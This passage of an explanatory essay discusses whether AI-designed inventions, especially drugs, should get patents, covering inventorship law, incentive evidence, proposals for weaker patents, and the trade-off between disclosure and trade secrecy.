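A company can patent a new use for an old drug, but once cheap generics are on sale, it can't easily stop pharmacists from dispensing them for that use. Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Markets for Innovation*, found that research investment and commercialisation nearly cease when the rights become unenforceable, and they put the value of the missing investment in the trillions of dollars. This is much stronger evidence than managers' opinions, because it compares similar inventions with and without enforceable rights. It shows what would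 happen if AI-designed drugs lost their protection, but it doesn't show that the human inventor requirement has taken that protection away.

So far, drug developers have had people to name as inventors. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a lung disease drug that had mid-stage trial results in 2025. Its chemists also made and tested dozens of candidate molecules, which gives the company a better claim to human inventorship than Thaler had. The law firm Sterne Kessler nevertheless warns that some patents on AI-generated molecules may be invalid from the day they issue. It wants Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor.

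### Should cheap inventions get weaker patents?

Gaétan de Rassenfosse, who with Jaffe and Waldfogel opposed a blanket refusal of rights, thinks the argument over AI inventors misses the main economic problem. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse (2026) argues that AI makes candidate inventions so cheap that patents may become a windfall for inventions that would have appeared anyway. The 3-SAT algorithm fits this argument well, since an OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time, though neither company had much prospect of a patent. If one company could have patented the result, the other might have had to pay to use its own discovery. But de Rassenfosse still sees a case for incentives in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where turning an idea into a product remains expensive.

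*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also argues that if AI discoveries get no protection, companies will be less likely to pay for expensive validation and more ideas will go unexplored. The paper also warns against rules that would give the owners of the most computing power too much influence over science. For example, a company could generate 10,000 molecules for a few thousand dollars, patent them all, and wait for somebody else to discover that one of them works. Regulatory exclusivity avoids this because a company earns it by completing trials, regardless of whether a person or an AI had the idea. *AI-Generated Inventions* (2024) suggests that cheaper invention may call for changes to the mix of patents, grants and other support for research.

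*Artificial Inventorship* proposes a sliding scale, with weaker patents for inventions that owe more to AI, on the ground that AI needs no incentive to invent. But the company that pays for drug trials does need one, and the trials cost the same whether a chemist or an AI system designed the molecule. A sliding scale would also reward companies for understating the AI's role, much as copyright law does now.

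Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage companies to publish them. The Federal Circuit dismissed this as speculative, but economists have long treated publication as one of the main benefits of patents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the alternatives to patents as weaker investment or secrecy, which slows the spread of knowledge. Publication only has this benefit if the patents teach readers something. Stanford law professor Lisa Ouellette would enforce the existing disclosure rules more strictly and reserve patents for people who have done real inventive work, according to the law school's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

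Without patents on AI inventions, the secrets drug companies kept would mostly be manufacturing methods, since competitors can identify the active ingredient in a pill on sale. If a company's AI system finds a catalyst that halves the cost of making an old drug, the company can use it in secret for decades and has little reason to disclose it without the offer of a patent.
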